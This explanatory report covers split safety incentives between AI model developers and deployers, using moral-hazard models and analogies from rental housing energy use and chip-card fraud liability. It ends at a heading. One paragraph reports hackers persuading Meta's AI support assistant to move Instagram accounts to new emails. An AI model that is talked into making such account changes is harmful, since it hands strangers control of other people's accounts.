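# Split incentives for AI safety between foundation model developers and deployers

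## How safety work is divided between AI developers and deployers

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few companies attempt it. Most companies that offer AI to the public rent access to somebody else's model and build a product around it. The upstream firm, which trains the model and supplies it to others, is the developer. The downstream firm, which builds or runs the product, is the deployer. (EU law uses "deployer" more narrowly, for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.)

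The developer and the deployer can both make an AI product safer, but each would rather the other paid for it. Economists speak of split incentives when one party pays for a precaution and another benefits. The textbook case is a rented flat, where the landlord would have to buy the insulation but the tenant pays the heating bill. With AI, the developer might pay for an extra round of safety training that spares the deployer a lawsuit. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety if it can charge more for a safer model. That reason weakens when buyers cannot tell how safe the model is, or when the people harmed are not buyers.

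### One chatbot and the firms behind it

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of several competing travel agencies that rent the same language model for chatbots that answer booking questions on their websites. When a customer asks about cancellation terms, the model may give unqualified legal advice, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the paper's main set-up, the developer loses nothing directly.

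The developer gathers and cleans the training text and trains the chatbot's underlying model on it. It trains the model further, on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, to decline certain requests. The developer then tests the model, for instance by having people try to make it break its rules. The agency can do none of this, because it usually doesn't receive the model. It sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. It cannot inspect the training data or remove a bad source. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, and Tsoy's model allows for this. Each of the agency's examples is more useful there, because it comes from the agency's own line of business. But the agency is still adjusting a model whose original training it did not control. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace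 Institute, a British research body, warns that small businesses serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

Other precautions are available only to the agency. It decides whether to have a chatbot and what it is for. It can limit the bot to questions about luggage and opening hours, and send anything about legal rights to an employee. It also decides whether the bot may issue refunds or only explain how to request them, which customer records the bot can read, and whether a person checks the answers. A developer with thousands of customers knows very little of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting split in knowledge, in which developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use them, while deployers know the use but may never hear about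 the failure modes.

Either firm can run filters and monitoring. A filter is a separate program that reads the customer's message or the model's reply and blocks it if it breaks a rule. The developer can run one on its servers for all customers. The agency can run its own, tuned to catch promises of refunds that its terms do not allow. Both can keep logs and check them for problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that user-facing firms often add such layers, including instructions to the model and safe-mode settings. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, guidance from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk managers, assigns content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logs to the firm that integrates the model. That firm must also pass the developer's terms of use on to its own customers.

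The division of safety work depends on the product. Under Microsoft's scheme, the company is responsible for the whole application when it sells a finished assistant such as Copilot, including the safety systems. When customers build on its Azure AI platform, Microsoft shares responsibility with them for the model's design, tuning and integration. When a customer brings its own model and rents only the servers, the customer is responsible for the model's security. In every case, the customer is responsible for how its own people use the system. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, also divides duties by role, and lists the complexity of managing vendors among the current problems. These schemes define each firm's tasks, but whether a firm does them depends a good deal on what it would lose by skipping them.

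### When a contract is enough

If a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, the expected harm is 10. The developer could add a filter, at a cost of 2, that would cut the chance to 5% and the expected harm to 5. The filter reduces expected harm by 5 and costs 2, so someone should install it.

If the deployer bears the loss and can check that the filter is in place, the two firms will agree on a price for it. The deployer would pay up to 5, and the developer would accept anything above 2. At a price of 3.5, each is better off by 1.5. The incentives are split because the developer does the work and the deployer benefits, but the contract gives the developer a reason to do it.

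If the deployer cannot check whether the filter is there, the developer can take the 3.5, leave the filter out and save the 2. The deployer would be slow to notice, because the chance of a period without an accident is 95% with the filter and 90% without it. A sensible deployer foresees this and refuses to pay extra, so the developer builds no filter and a gain of 3 is lost. This is moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care because its effort is hidden and someone else bears part of the loss.

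Reed and colleagues give reasons to expect this kind of ignorance in AI. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. A deployer can still learn something by asking several rival models the same awkward questions. This fits the economist Bengt Holmström's result, in the 1981 working-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information. The information is less useful if the deployer cannot act on it, though, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another.

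The third case involves an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the contract and that no contracting firm has to pay for. Suppose the chatbot invents a strict cancellation policy for a small hotel, the hotel loses bookings, and nobody compensates it. The deployer gains nothing from the filter, so it will not pay even 1 for it. The hotel would pay up to 5, but it has no contract with either firm and probably does not know that the chatbot exists. An audit of the developer's systems could make a bargain possible in the second case, but an audit alone would not help here because the deployer would still have no reason to pay for the filter. Some rule has to put the loss onto one of the firms before they have anything to bargain about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about deployers using a formal model, in which the effort they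 put into checking an AI system's work falls to zero as their share of the social cost does.

When a developer has many customers, a safety measure can be worth buying for the group but not for any single customer. For example, a filter might cost 20 and be worth 5 to each of ten deployers. Tsoy models a version of this problem. The developer has some reason to invest, because a safer model earns higher access fees, but it bargains with each deployer separately and captures only part of the value. How much it captures depends on its bargaining power, φ, a number between 0 and 1. If customers pay a subscription and also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer invests the amount that would maximize the industry's joint profit, multiplied by φ^(1/(1−ρ)). Here ρ measures how well the developer's safety data carry over to the customers' tasks. If φ and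 ρ are both one half, the developer supplies a quarter of the safety data that would maximize joint profit. The deployers would collectively gain by paying for more, but they can't arrange this by negotiating separately.

In the same model, by contrast, competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and the main comparisons do not count harm to consumers.

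### Two firms and one loss

In practice, both the developer's and the agency's choices affect safety, and neither firm can verify the other's effort. This two-sided moral hazard is harder to fix than the one-sided case discussed so far, in which only the developer could affect safety.

Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), describe the problem of how to pay the members of a team when nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only the total output. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the classic treatment. For a developer and a deployer, the output is the harm they jointly avoid.

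A simple model shows the difficulty. Each of two firms chooses a level of care, e, which reduces expected harm by b times e and costs the firm e²/2, so each additional unit of care costs more than the last. The first best is the level of care that maximises total benefit minus total cost, whoever pays. For each firm this is e = b, where the cost of a little more care equals the harm it prevents. Together the firms then avoid harm worth 2b² and spend b² on care, for a net gain of b².

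Suppose the firms split the loss equally. Each saves only half of the harm it prevents, so it stops at e = b/2. Together they avoid harm worth b², spend b²/4, and achieve three quarters of the possible gain. If one firm carries the whole loss, it takes full care and the other takes none. The harm avoided is again b², but the cost rises to b²/2 because all the effort comes from one firm, including its most expensive units. This leaves half of the possible gain.

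With b = 2 and an expected harm of 10 to begin with, the figures look like this:

| Who pays for the harm | Developer's care | Deployer's care | Expected harm left | Total cost of care | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer pays all | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
| Each pays half | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 (75%) |
| Each pays all | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 (100%) |

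No division of the loss between developer and deployer will lead both to take full care. A firm takes full care only if it bears 100% of any additional loss, and so saves the full amount of any harm it prevents. For both firms to take full care, their shares would have to add up to 200%, but the shares of a single loss add up to only 100%. Payments between the firms do not help, because the other must pay whatever one firm receives.

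The equal split is best only because the two firms are equally good at prevention. If a unit of the developer's care prevents twice as much harm as a unit of the deployer's, the best split puts 80% of the loss on the developer and achieves 84% of the possible gain. Putting all of the loss on the developer achieves 80%, while putting it all on the deployer achieves 20%. A rule that puts the whole loss on one firm can therefore be nearly as good as the best split or very bad, depending on which firm bears it. Nobody knows the value of b for a real developer or travel agency.

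The last row of the table shows a solution. If each firm pays the full loss, it weighs the whole harm against its own costs and chooses e = b. But the firms then pay a total of 200 for a harm of 100. The victim needs only 100, so the rest has to go to someone outside the arrangement, such as the state. Holmström's scheme depends on this payment to an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that the scheme produces first-best effort from members who are indifferent to risk, but generally not from members who dislike it. In practice, having to pay twice the damage also gives the two firms a strong reason to conceal it.

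A negligence standard produces the same care without the double payment. Suppose a court requires two units of care from each firm. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, a firm that falls short pays for the harm, and if both fall short, they share the damages. If the deployer complies, the developer can spend 2 on full care and owe no damages. If the developer took only one unit of care, it would spend 0.5 and face expected damages of 4, so it complies, and so does the deployer. The victim would then bear the remaining expected harm of 2, which seems harsh, but the law can make the deployer pay for it whenever the developer has met the standard. The deployer still takes full care because it now bears the whole loss, and the total damages paid equal the harm.

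A court has to establish facts afterwards that neither firm could find out beforehand. It can order firms to hand over test results and logs, which a customer usually cannot do. But it may still set the required level of care too high or too low, or see only the kinds of effort that leave written records.

The model also assumes that one firm's care does not change the value of the other's. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, deployers cut back on safety training as the developer does more, though never by so much that the combined level falls. Under other assumptions, a minimum safety rule can leave the final product less safe than it would be without the rule.

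### Firms that cannot pay

This analysis assumes that firms can pay the damages they owe. A judgment-proof firm is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, so liability deters it only weakly. Suppose the deployer, rather than the developer, must install the earlier example's filter, which costs 2 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 by five percentage points. If the deployer is a start-up with assets of 20, it can lose at most 20, so the filter saves it only 5% of 20, or 1, and it will not buy the filter. The filter would pay for itself only if the start-up had assets of at least 40. A supply contract that caps a firm's liability at 20 weakens the incentive in the same way, even if the firm is rich.

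*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) cites 1987 work by the legal economist Steven Shavell for the general principle that a party with no exposure to a loss invests too little in preventing it. If a deployer has no money to pay for harm, holding the developer liable gets the victim paid, since the developer usually has more money, but it does not restore the deployer's reason to supervise its chatbot. This case is the row with the 50% gain in the model. Large developers face the same problem, because a big enough disaster would exceed any company's assets.

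### One firm in both roles

If a single company trains the AI model and runs the product, safety work is no longer divided. The company chooses both levels of care and bears the loss once, so it has an incentive to choose the first-best levels. In the economic model, integration gives the same result as the last row of the table, without the double payment. It also has drawbacks that the economic model leaves out. A developer cannot run every travel agency, and it would lose the local knowledge that made the agency's precautions worth having.

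Externalities also remain when one company both develops and deploys an AI system. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and took the accounts over. Meta had both built and deployed the assistant, so it controlled both the model's resistance to trickery and the assistant's ability to change email addresses. The harm fell on the account holders. The stolen accounts included the retailer Sephora's and the former Obama White House account. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) includes the case in its dataset of AI incidents and company filings. In its annual filing three months before the attack, Meta had warned investors in general terms about attacks of this type.

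Even when one firm both develops and deploys an AI system, there is no guarantee that anyone will answer for a failure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of the cases, but in only 33% of those for which the database recorded a public response.

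### Who bears the harm

Incident records give a rough picture of whom AI systems harm. In the sample that Richards and colleagues examined, 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary life and 35% harmed users of the system, though the categories overlap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that most publicly reported generative AI incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system, such as the subject of a faked image or a magazine flooded with machine-written submissions. Their position is more like the hotel's than the travel agency's. Reporters prefer surprising and controversial stories, so the true proportions could be quite different.

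The same records are less informative about split incentives. The 45% of incidents in which one firm was both developer and deployer cover every sort of AI, including Tesla crashes and social media feeds, so that figure doesn't show how companies sell foundation models. In another 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer is known, and four fifths of those involved deepfakes. The rest include both incidents with two known firms and incidents where only one is known. Some individual cases show what hidden effort looks like from outside. When a hospital's sepsis-prediction system made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The hospital may have tailored it badly, but an outsider could not easily tell.

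*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) attributes fault to the developer in 73.6% of the workplace tasks in which a misaligned AI caused an incident. The study counts an AI as misaligned if it had traits workers would not have wanted, such as speed where they preferred explanations. It holds the developer responsible whenever the system's design departs from those preferences, without considering whether the employer should have bought a different system or checked the output. The figure therefore cannot show how much each side could have prevented.

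Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. This rule does not clearly cover harms that cost the company nothing. The researchers sorted 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the companies involved had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after it.

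Disclosure was very uneven across types of harm. Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as security holes, false answers and malfunctions, but in only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance and damage to the supply of reliable news. This gap is about what one would expect if firms attend to harms that lead to lawsuits or lost sales and overlook harms spread across the public. Part of it comes from how finely the risks are categorized. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of social system harms drops from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%.

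Risk disclosures do not show how much a company spends on safety, since it can warn investors about chatbot errors without trying to prevent them, or spend heavily on prevention without mentioning it. Allmendinger and colleagues studied filings rather than costs, and they note that an undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept the cost private. In their comparison of roles, companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, 38% where they both supplied and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. This difference does not establish that deployers spend less on safety, because they may simply be relying on general warnings about defective products.

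Their results also don't include a count of how often the upstream supplier and the deployer were different firms. The main analysis links each incident to the provider and deployer of the finished system, and leaves out suppliers of components such as the underlying model. When the researchers added those suppliers as a check, they gained 53 incidents and the overall shares barely changed. But those 53 are only the extra incidents that could be matched because a listed company had supplied a component. OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, is missing from the filings because it is private. The coding scheme records deployers, providers and upstream suppliers separately for each incident, so someone could make the count.

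## Rented buildings: where split incentives have been measured

Economists have estimated how much household energy use is affected by split incentives, a kind of count that the AI incident records lack, and how much energy those incentives waste. *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption* (Gillingham, Harding and Rapson, 2011) cites an earlier estimate that split incentives may affect 35% of the energy used in American homes. For California, the paper estimates that eliminating the problem would save at most about 2% of natural gas and 1% of electricity. These savings are much smaller because the 35% includes all the energy used in homes where one party makes a decision and another pays for it. People would use most of that energy anyway, since even a well-insulated home needs heating.

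### Two ways to split an energy bill

A landlord chooses the insulation, the boiler and usually the fridge, and the tenant sets the thermostat. If the tenant pays for energy, the tenant has a reason to turn the heating down at night, but the landlord gains from insulating the roof only if the rent goes up. If the rent includes heating, the landlord saves money by insulating, but the tenant can leave the heating on all day for free. Under either lease, one of them has no direct reason to save energy, just as one firm in the earlier model took no care when the other had to pay for all the harm.

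Gillingham and colleagues sorted households by whether they owned their home and whether they paid to heat it. In the colder parts of California, 76% did both, so they had no split incentive. Another 22% rented and paid for heating, and only 2% rented with heating included. Landlords who skimp on insulation could therefore affect far more homes than tenants who waste heat they don't pay for.

### Why rents do not settle the matter

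Suppose insulation would cut a flat's heating bill by $300 a year. A tenant who knew this would pay up to $300 more in annual rent, and the landlord would install insulation whenever it cost less than the extra rent. Now suppose half of all flats have insulation but tenants can't tell which. A tenant might pay $150 extra for any flat, since that is the average saving. The landlord collects the $150 with or without insulation, so installing it earns nothing. As landlords stop installing it, tenants come to expect smaller savings, and the extra rent they will pay falls below $150.

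Low past bills don't prove to prospective tenants that a building is well insulated. Levinson and Niemann (2004), in *Energy use by apartment tenants when landlords pay for utilities*, point out that they may only mean that the last tenant was often away or put up with the cold. Including heating in the rent is a believable sign of good insulation, because the offer would be expensive for the landlord of a draughty building, but it removes the tenant's reason to economise.

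Myers (2020), in *Asymmetric information in residential rental markets*, tested whether tenants lack this information. In the northeastern United States, some rented homes have oil heating and others have gas. When oil becomes more expensive relative to gas, an oil-heated home is a worse deal for a tenant who pays the heating bill, so its rent should fall. A 2013 version of the paper, *Does Asymmetric Information in Residential Rental Markets Lead to an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, found that rents followed fuel costs where landlords paid for heating. Where tenants paid, it found no effect on rents distinguishable from zero.

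This design compares two groups of rented homes as fuel prices change, so it does not require renters to resemble homeowners. Failing to detect an effect is weaker than showing that there is none, but the two groups differ in the way we would expect if information were hidden. The consequences can be large for particular decisions. *Utilities Included* (Jessoe, Papineau and Rapson, 2020) reports Myers's earlier finding that slow replacement of oil boilers with gas ones led to 37% higher annual heating costs between 1990 and 2009. That figure covers one expensive piece of equipment in one region, so it is weak evidence about energy use as a whole.

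### What landlords leave out

Gillingham and colleagues analyzed a 2003 survey of 20,933 California households. After adjusting for features of the home and its occupants, owners who paid for their heating were about 20 percentage points more likely than renters to have attic or ceiling insulation, and about 13 points more likely to have insulation in their outside walls.

Rented homes may differ from owned ones for reasons unrelated to who pays the bill, so comparing renters with each other is a better test. If split incentives are to blame, renters who pay for heating should have worse insulation than renters whose landlords pay. They were 9 percentage points less likely to have wall insulation, though the estimate is imprecise, and there was no detectable difference in attic insulation. Owners who did not pay for their own heating were 23 percentage points more likely to have attic insulation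 than owners who did, which does not fit the theory. One suggested explanation is that whoever ran those buildings and paid for the heating had also been involved in constructing them.

To estimate the waste, the researchers calculated how much gas would be saved if renters were as likely as owners to have insulation. The average renter using gas would save about 605 cubic feet a year, compared with average household use of 32,572. The saving is small partly because most California homes already had some insulation. The researchers chose generous assumptions to get a rough upper bound, but that bound is for a mild climate. The survey also recorded only whether insulation was present, so it could not show whether landlords had bought thinner or cheaper material.

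Davis (2012), in *Evaluating the Slow Adoption of Energy Efficient Investments*, similarly compared the appliances of 2,979 homeowners and 1,219 renters in a 2005 national survey. The main analysis excludes renters whose rent included energy. After adjusting for income, household make-up, electricity prices, weather and region, Davis found that renters were 6.7 percentage points less likely than homeowners to report an efficient refrigerator and 9.5 points less likely to report an efficient dishwasher. For room air conditioners, which tenants often buy themselves, the difference was under one point and could easily have been due to chance.

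Homeowners may know more about their appliances, which would inflate the gap. Davis therefore looked at front-loading washing machines, which use much less energy and which anyone can recognise. Renters were 3.1 percentage points less likely to have one, a large difference when only 8% of households with a washer had a front-loader. Two other explanations are harder to exclude. Landlords may buy cheap appliances because tenants treat them roughly, or renters may care less about efficiency.

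Landlords who pay the energy bill have a strong incentive to buy efficient appliances, yet Davis found that their tenants were 7.4 percentage points less likely than homeowners to have an efficient refrigerator, about the same gap as for other renters. Davis notes that these tenants mostly live in small flats in older buildings, where fewer efficient models fit. That may explain the result, but if so, some of the overall gap between owners and renters probably comes from the buildings rather than from split incentives.

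Even if split incentives explain the whole gap, the waste is modest. Giving renters the same appliances as comparable homeowners would save about 0.5% of the energy used in rented homes, or $93 million a year. Davis's estimate leaves out heating. In *The split incentives energy efficiency problem*, Melvin (2018) used the 2009 round of the same survey and found that when tenants paid for energy, there was underinvestment in space heating, water heating, windows and insulation, which raised their bills by nearly 2%.

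### What tenants use when energy is free

Tenants whose rent includes heating may keep their flats warmer because extra heat costs them nothing, or because people who like warm flats look for such leases. Levinson and Niemann tried to separate the two explanations using four national surveys from 1987 to 1997, covering 4,913 rented homes. They predicted which homes would have heating included, partly from facts that should not affect how warm a tenant likes to be, such as the number of flats in the building. They then used those predictions to correct the comparison of temperatures.

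With the correction, free heating raised the winter temperature by about 1.8°F when tenants were out, compared with 2.7°F in a simpler analysis. When they were home, the difference was under half a degree and not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that these temperature differences raised fuel spending by only 0.5 to 0.75%, or by 1.7% using engineers' rules of thumb. They did not have fuel readings for most homes with free heating, so they worked from thermostat settings. A tenant who turns up the heating and opens a window would use more fuel than those settings suggest.

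They also found that the extra rent landlords collected did not cover the cost of the extra fuel. If tenants valued the certainty of a fixed bill, they would pay at least the full cost. The shortfall suggests that landlords have their own reasons for including heat, such as the expense of separate meters or the savings from using one large boiler. Forcing every landlord to bill tenants separately could therefore cost more than it saves.

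Other estimates are larger. Jessoe and colleagues report that Elinder and co-authors found electricity use fell by close to 25% when Swedish apartments moved from landlord-paid to tenant-paid electricity, largely because of the heaviest users. According to Georgia Tech, its economist Dylan Brewer estimated that landlord-paid heating leads American renters to use an extra $590 million of heat a year and causes $246 million in pollution costs. These national totals come from only a small minority of homes.

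Jessoe and colleagues studied monthly electricity bills from 1,074 commercial customers in Connecticut between 2007 and 2011. A firm whose landlord pays for electricity may use more simply because it runs more machines, so the researchers compared how much each firm's use rose in hot weather. The utility read meters on different days, so firms billed for the same month had experienced different temperatures. This let the researchers test whether hot weather raised consumption more when the landlord paid.

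Moving the largest tenth of firms from landlord-paid to tenant-paid electricity contracts would cut their electricity use by up to 14% in summer and about 3% over the year. For the other 90% of firms, the type of contract made no measurable difference, perhaps because the possible savings were too small to justify the effort. The result for large firms is based on 110 businesses, of which only 19 had landlord-paid electricity. The researchers checked that no single one of those 19 was responsible for the result, but the group is still small.

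| Study | Who was compared | Estimated waste |
|---|---|---|
| Gillingham and colleagues | Owners and renters, California, 2003 | At most about 2% of gas and 1% of electricity |
| Davis | Owners and renters who pay for energy, US, 2005 | About 0.5% of energy in rented homes, appliances only |
| Levinson and Niemann | Renters with and without free heating, US, 1987–1997 | 0.5–0.75% of fuel spending |
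| Jessoe and colleagues | Firms with and without free electricity, Connecticut, 2007–2011 | About 3% a year for the largest tenth, none measurable for the rest |

These percentages are shares of energy use. The energy efficiency gap is the shortfall between the investments that would pay for themselves and those that people make. None of the four studies calculated how much of that gap split incentives explain. Homeowners also pass up investments that would save them money, so rented homes could match owner-occupied ones and still lack investments that would pay for themselves.

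### Labels, meters and shared savings

If tenants can't see how efficient an apartment is, an obvious remedy is to tell them. ACEEE (2022), an American energy-efficiency research group, tested energy labels on rental listings. Grist reports that renters with this information would be 21% more likely to choose an efficient apartment. This is evidence about choices between listings, and does not show that landlords would upgrade their buildings in response or that anyone would use less energy.

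Since October 2008, almost every home in England and Wales has needed an energy performance certificate before its owner can sell or let it. Clara, Cocco and colleagues (2022), in *Investments that Make our Homes Greener*, examined the certificates issued before April 2015. Rented homes had better ratings overall than owner-occupied ones, but only because more of them were flats, which have fewer outside walls. Among flats, 21.6% of privately rented ones had ratings in the bottom third of the researchers' scale, compared with 19% of owner-occupied ones. The certificates had not removed this small difference after more than six years, but these figures don't show how large it would have been without them.

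*The Energy Efficiency Gap in the Rental Housing Market* (Lambin, Schleich and Faure, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which energy certificates lead landlords to make the best investments only if tenants pay their energy costs in full. A tenant with free heating has no reason to pay extra rent for a good rating.

Separate metering makes it possible to charge tenants for the electricity they use. Jessoe and colleagues calculate that for the largest commercial tenants, the savings would repay the cost of a sub-meter in under a year. They found no saving for the smallest 90% of firms. Their estimate covers only how electricity use responds to temperature. A landlord who no longer pays the electricity bill has less reason to buy efficient equipment, and they warn that this could reduce or even reverse the saving.

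A green lease is meant to give both landlord and tenant a financial reason to save energy. The landlord pays for an improvement and recovers the cost from the tenant out of the lower bills. For example, if insulation costs $1,000 and saves $150 a year, the lease could add $100 a year to the rent. The tenant would be $50 better off each year, and the landlord would recover the $1,000 in ten years, even if several tenants came and went. They still have to agree on how much the insulation saved, which is difficult because the bill also depends on the weather and the tenant's habits. None of the studies in the table tested such a lease, so the case for it rests on theory.

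### The minimum standard in England and Wales

A minimum standard applies whether or not tenants notice a home's energy efficiency. In March 2015, the UK Parliament approved a rule that privately rented homes in England and Wales must reach band E on their energy performance certificate, which means at least 39 points out of 100. The rule covered new tenancies from April 2018 and existing ones from April 2020. A landlord who spends £3,500 on improvements and still can't reach band E can apply for an exemption.

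The campaign group Generation Rent reports that regulation has cut the share of the least efficient homes in England's private rented sector from 14% to 5%. These figures measure compliance and don't show how many homes were upgraded because of the regulation. Some landlords might have upgraded anyway, and others might have sold their worst properties to people who now live in them.

Clara and colleagues went further by comparing rented homes, before and after the rule was approved, with owner-occupied homes, which it did not cover. They had certificates for about 14 million properties, including at least two for 3.1 million of them, so they could see what had changed in those homes. Investment rose in the rented sector relative to the owner-occupied one, especially in homes with low ratings. The comparison removes the effect of general trends such as better light bulbs, provided that rented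 and owner-occupied homes would otherwise have followed the same trend. Homes with a second certificate are not typical, since owners who have made improvements are more likely to request one.

Both landlords and homeowners mostly chose cheap improvements such as low-energy lighting, heating controls and roof insulation. They rarely insulated walls, especially solid brick ones, which are expensive to treat. By 2018, rented homes clustered just above the 39-point threshold. Landlords may have done only what the rule required or pressed assessors for a generous rating.

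The ratings come from software that assumes standard occupants. If a family keeps the house warmer after the insulation is improved, the rating improves but the bill may hardly fall. Clara and colleagues cite earlier research in which such projections overestimated actual energy savings. Their results therefore show that the rule led to upgrades, but not how much less energy tenants used. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* on the government's review notes that the department had given no further estimate of the policy's overall monetary impact.

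The rule was meant to cut carbon emissions as well as bills, but the points measure the cost of running a home. Electricity costs more per unit than gas, so a landlord could gain points by replacing electric heating with a gas boiler, even as the electricity supply was becoming cleaner. Clara and colleagues found that emissions improved less than efficiency ratings did. The UK government's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes* nonetheless sets a stricter target of band C for all tenancies by 2030, using redesigned certificates.

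### From heating bills to AI harm

A count of AI incidents involving a separate developer and deployer would correspond to the 35% figure for American homes. It would show where split incentives could matter, but not how much harm they cause. To measure that harm, researchers would need to compare similar AI products under contracts that put the losses on different firms. They would face the same selection problem, since a cautious deployer may choose both a safer model and a contract that protects the deployer.

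Losses are also hard to attribute in both rented buildings and AI deployment. An old heating bill reflects the last tenant's habits as well as the insulation, and another customer's complaints about a chatbot reflect how that customer set it up as well as the developer's safety training.

Split incentives are much harder to measure in AI than in rented buildings. Meters record every building's energy use each month, and researchers can detect a difference of a few percent. Suppose a filter halves a deployer's chance of an accident from 10% a year to 5%. A study would need to follow about 430 deployers with the filter and 430 without it for a year to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the filter cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, the study would need about 47,000 in each group. Few developers have that many comparable customers, and a deployer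 with one chatbot could never learn the filter's effect from its own experience.

The small effects in housing are also a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI. A tenant pays for missing insulation through higher heating bills, and can complain, move out or buy thicker curtains. Pollution is the main cost to outsiders, and Brewer estimates it at less than half of the extra spending on heat. With AI, outsiders may bear nearly all of the harm, as when someone uses a model to fake a photograph of a stranger. A safety rating based on deployers' losses could therefore repeat the mistake in the English and Welsh certificates. Developers would improve their scores by preventing errors that cost deployers money, even if the harm to everyone else stayed the same.

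## Payment cards: moving fraud losses to the party that could prevent them

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can change who pays for fraud in millions of shops at once, whereas landlords and tenants settle who pays for energy one lease at a time. The networks can do this because every bank and shop that handles their cards has agreed to follow their rules. In October 2015 they used this power to get American shops to replace their card terminals.

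The old terminals read a magnetic stripe, which holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it has a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, so a copied code is nearly useless. But this works only if the bank that issues the card (the issuer) puts a chip in it and the shop has a terminal that can read the chip. Before the change, issuers generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought a chip terminal mostly saved the banks money.

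### One fraudulent purchase

Suppose a criminal copies the stripe on a woman's card, writes the data onto a blank card and buys a $500 television. She reports the purchase, and her bank refunds her. Before October 2015, the bank would usually have absorbed the loss, and the shop would have kept its $500.

Since then, the outcome has depended on who had the right equipment. If her real card has a chip and the shop's terminal reads only stripes, the bank can file a chargeback. The company that processes the shop's card payments takes $500 from the shop's account and returns it to the bank, so the shop loses both the television and the money. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, set out the general rule, which varies slightly by network:

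| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who paid before October 2015 | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Shop |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |

Only one row changed, but it gave both banks and shops a reason to adopt chips. Once a bank put chips on its cards, shops with stripe-only terminals had to pay for counterfeits used there, instead of the bank. The rule resembles the negligence standard in the earlier model. A shop with the right terminal owes nothing. The bank bears whatever fraud remains, so it still has a reason to watch for suspicious purchases.

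### Did the rule get shops to upgrade?

The number of American locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80% of storefronts (Visa, 2019). In 2015, fewer than 5% of in-person purchases used a chip card at a chip terminal. By 2022, the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025).

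Not upgrading cost shops money. Hayashi and colleagues collected data from payment processors for the year before the change and the year just after it. Shops' losses from in-person fraud rose from about 1 basis point of sales ($1 in every $10,000) to 6.9. In the second year, shops lost 9.24 basis points on stripe purchases and 0.02 on chip purchases. A shop taking $200,000 a year through a stripe terminal would lose about $185 on average, but a department store would lose about $510 and a restaurant about $60.

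Merchants with more to lose from fraud generally adopted chip terminals faster. Chip purchases made up 32% of in-person sales at department stores and 46% at grocery, food and drug stores, but only 13% at restaurants. This fits the idea that merchants compared the price of a terminal with the fraud it would prevent. Size may also explain part of the difference, because payment processors may have certified large merchants first.

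Petrol stations provide a rough comparison group because the networks exempted them until October 2020. Their chip share in the first year was just 1%. Pumps are harder to convert than shop tills, so the exemption doesn't explain the whole difference. But the difference, together with the timing of the change elsewhere, is good evidence that the rule sped up the switch.

A shop had to have its new terminal certified before it could process chip payments. Some small and medium-sized shops bought terminals in time but could not get them certified by the deadline, so they were still liable for the fraud losses. Visa responded in 2016 by blocking chargebacks for counterfeit purchases under $25 and limiting how many an issuer could file for each account.

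### What happened to counterfeit fraud

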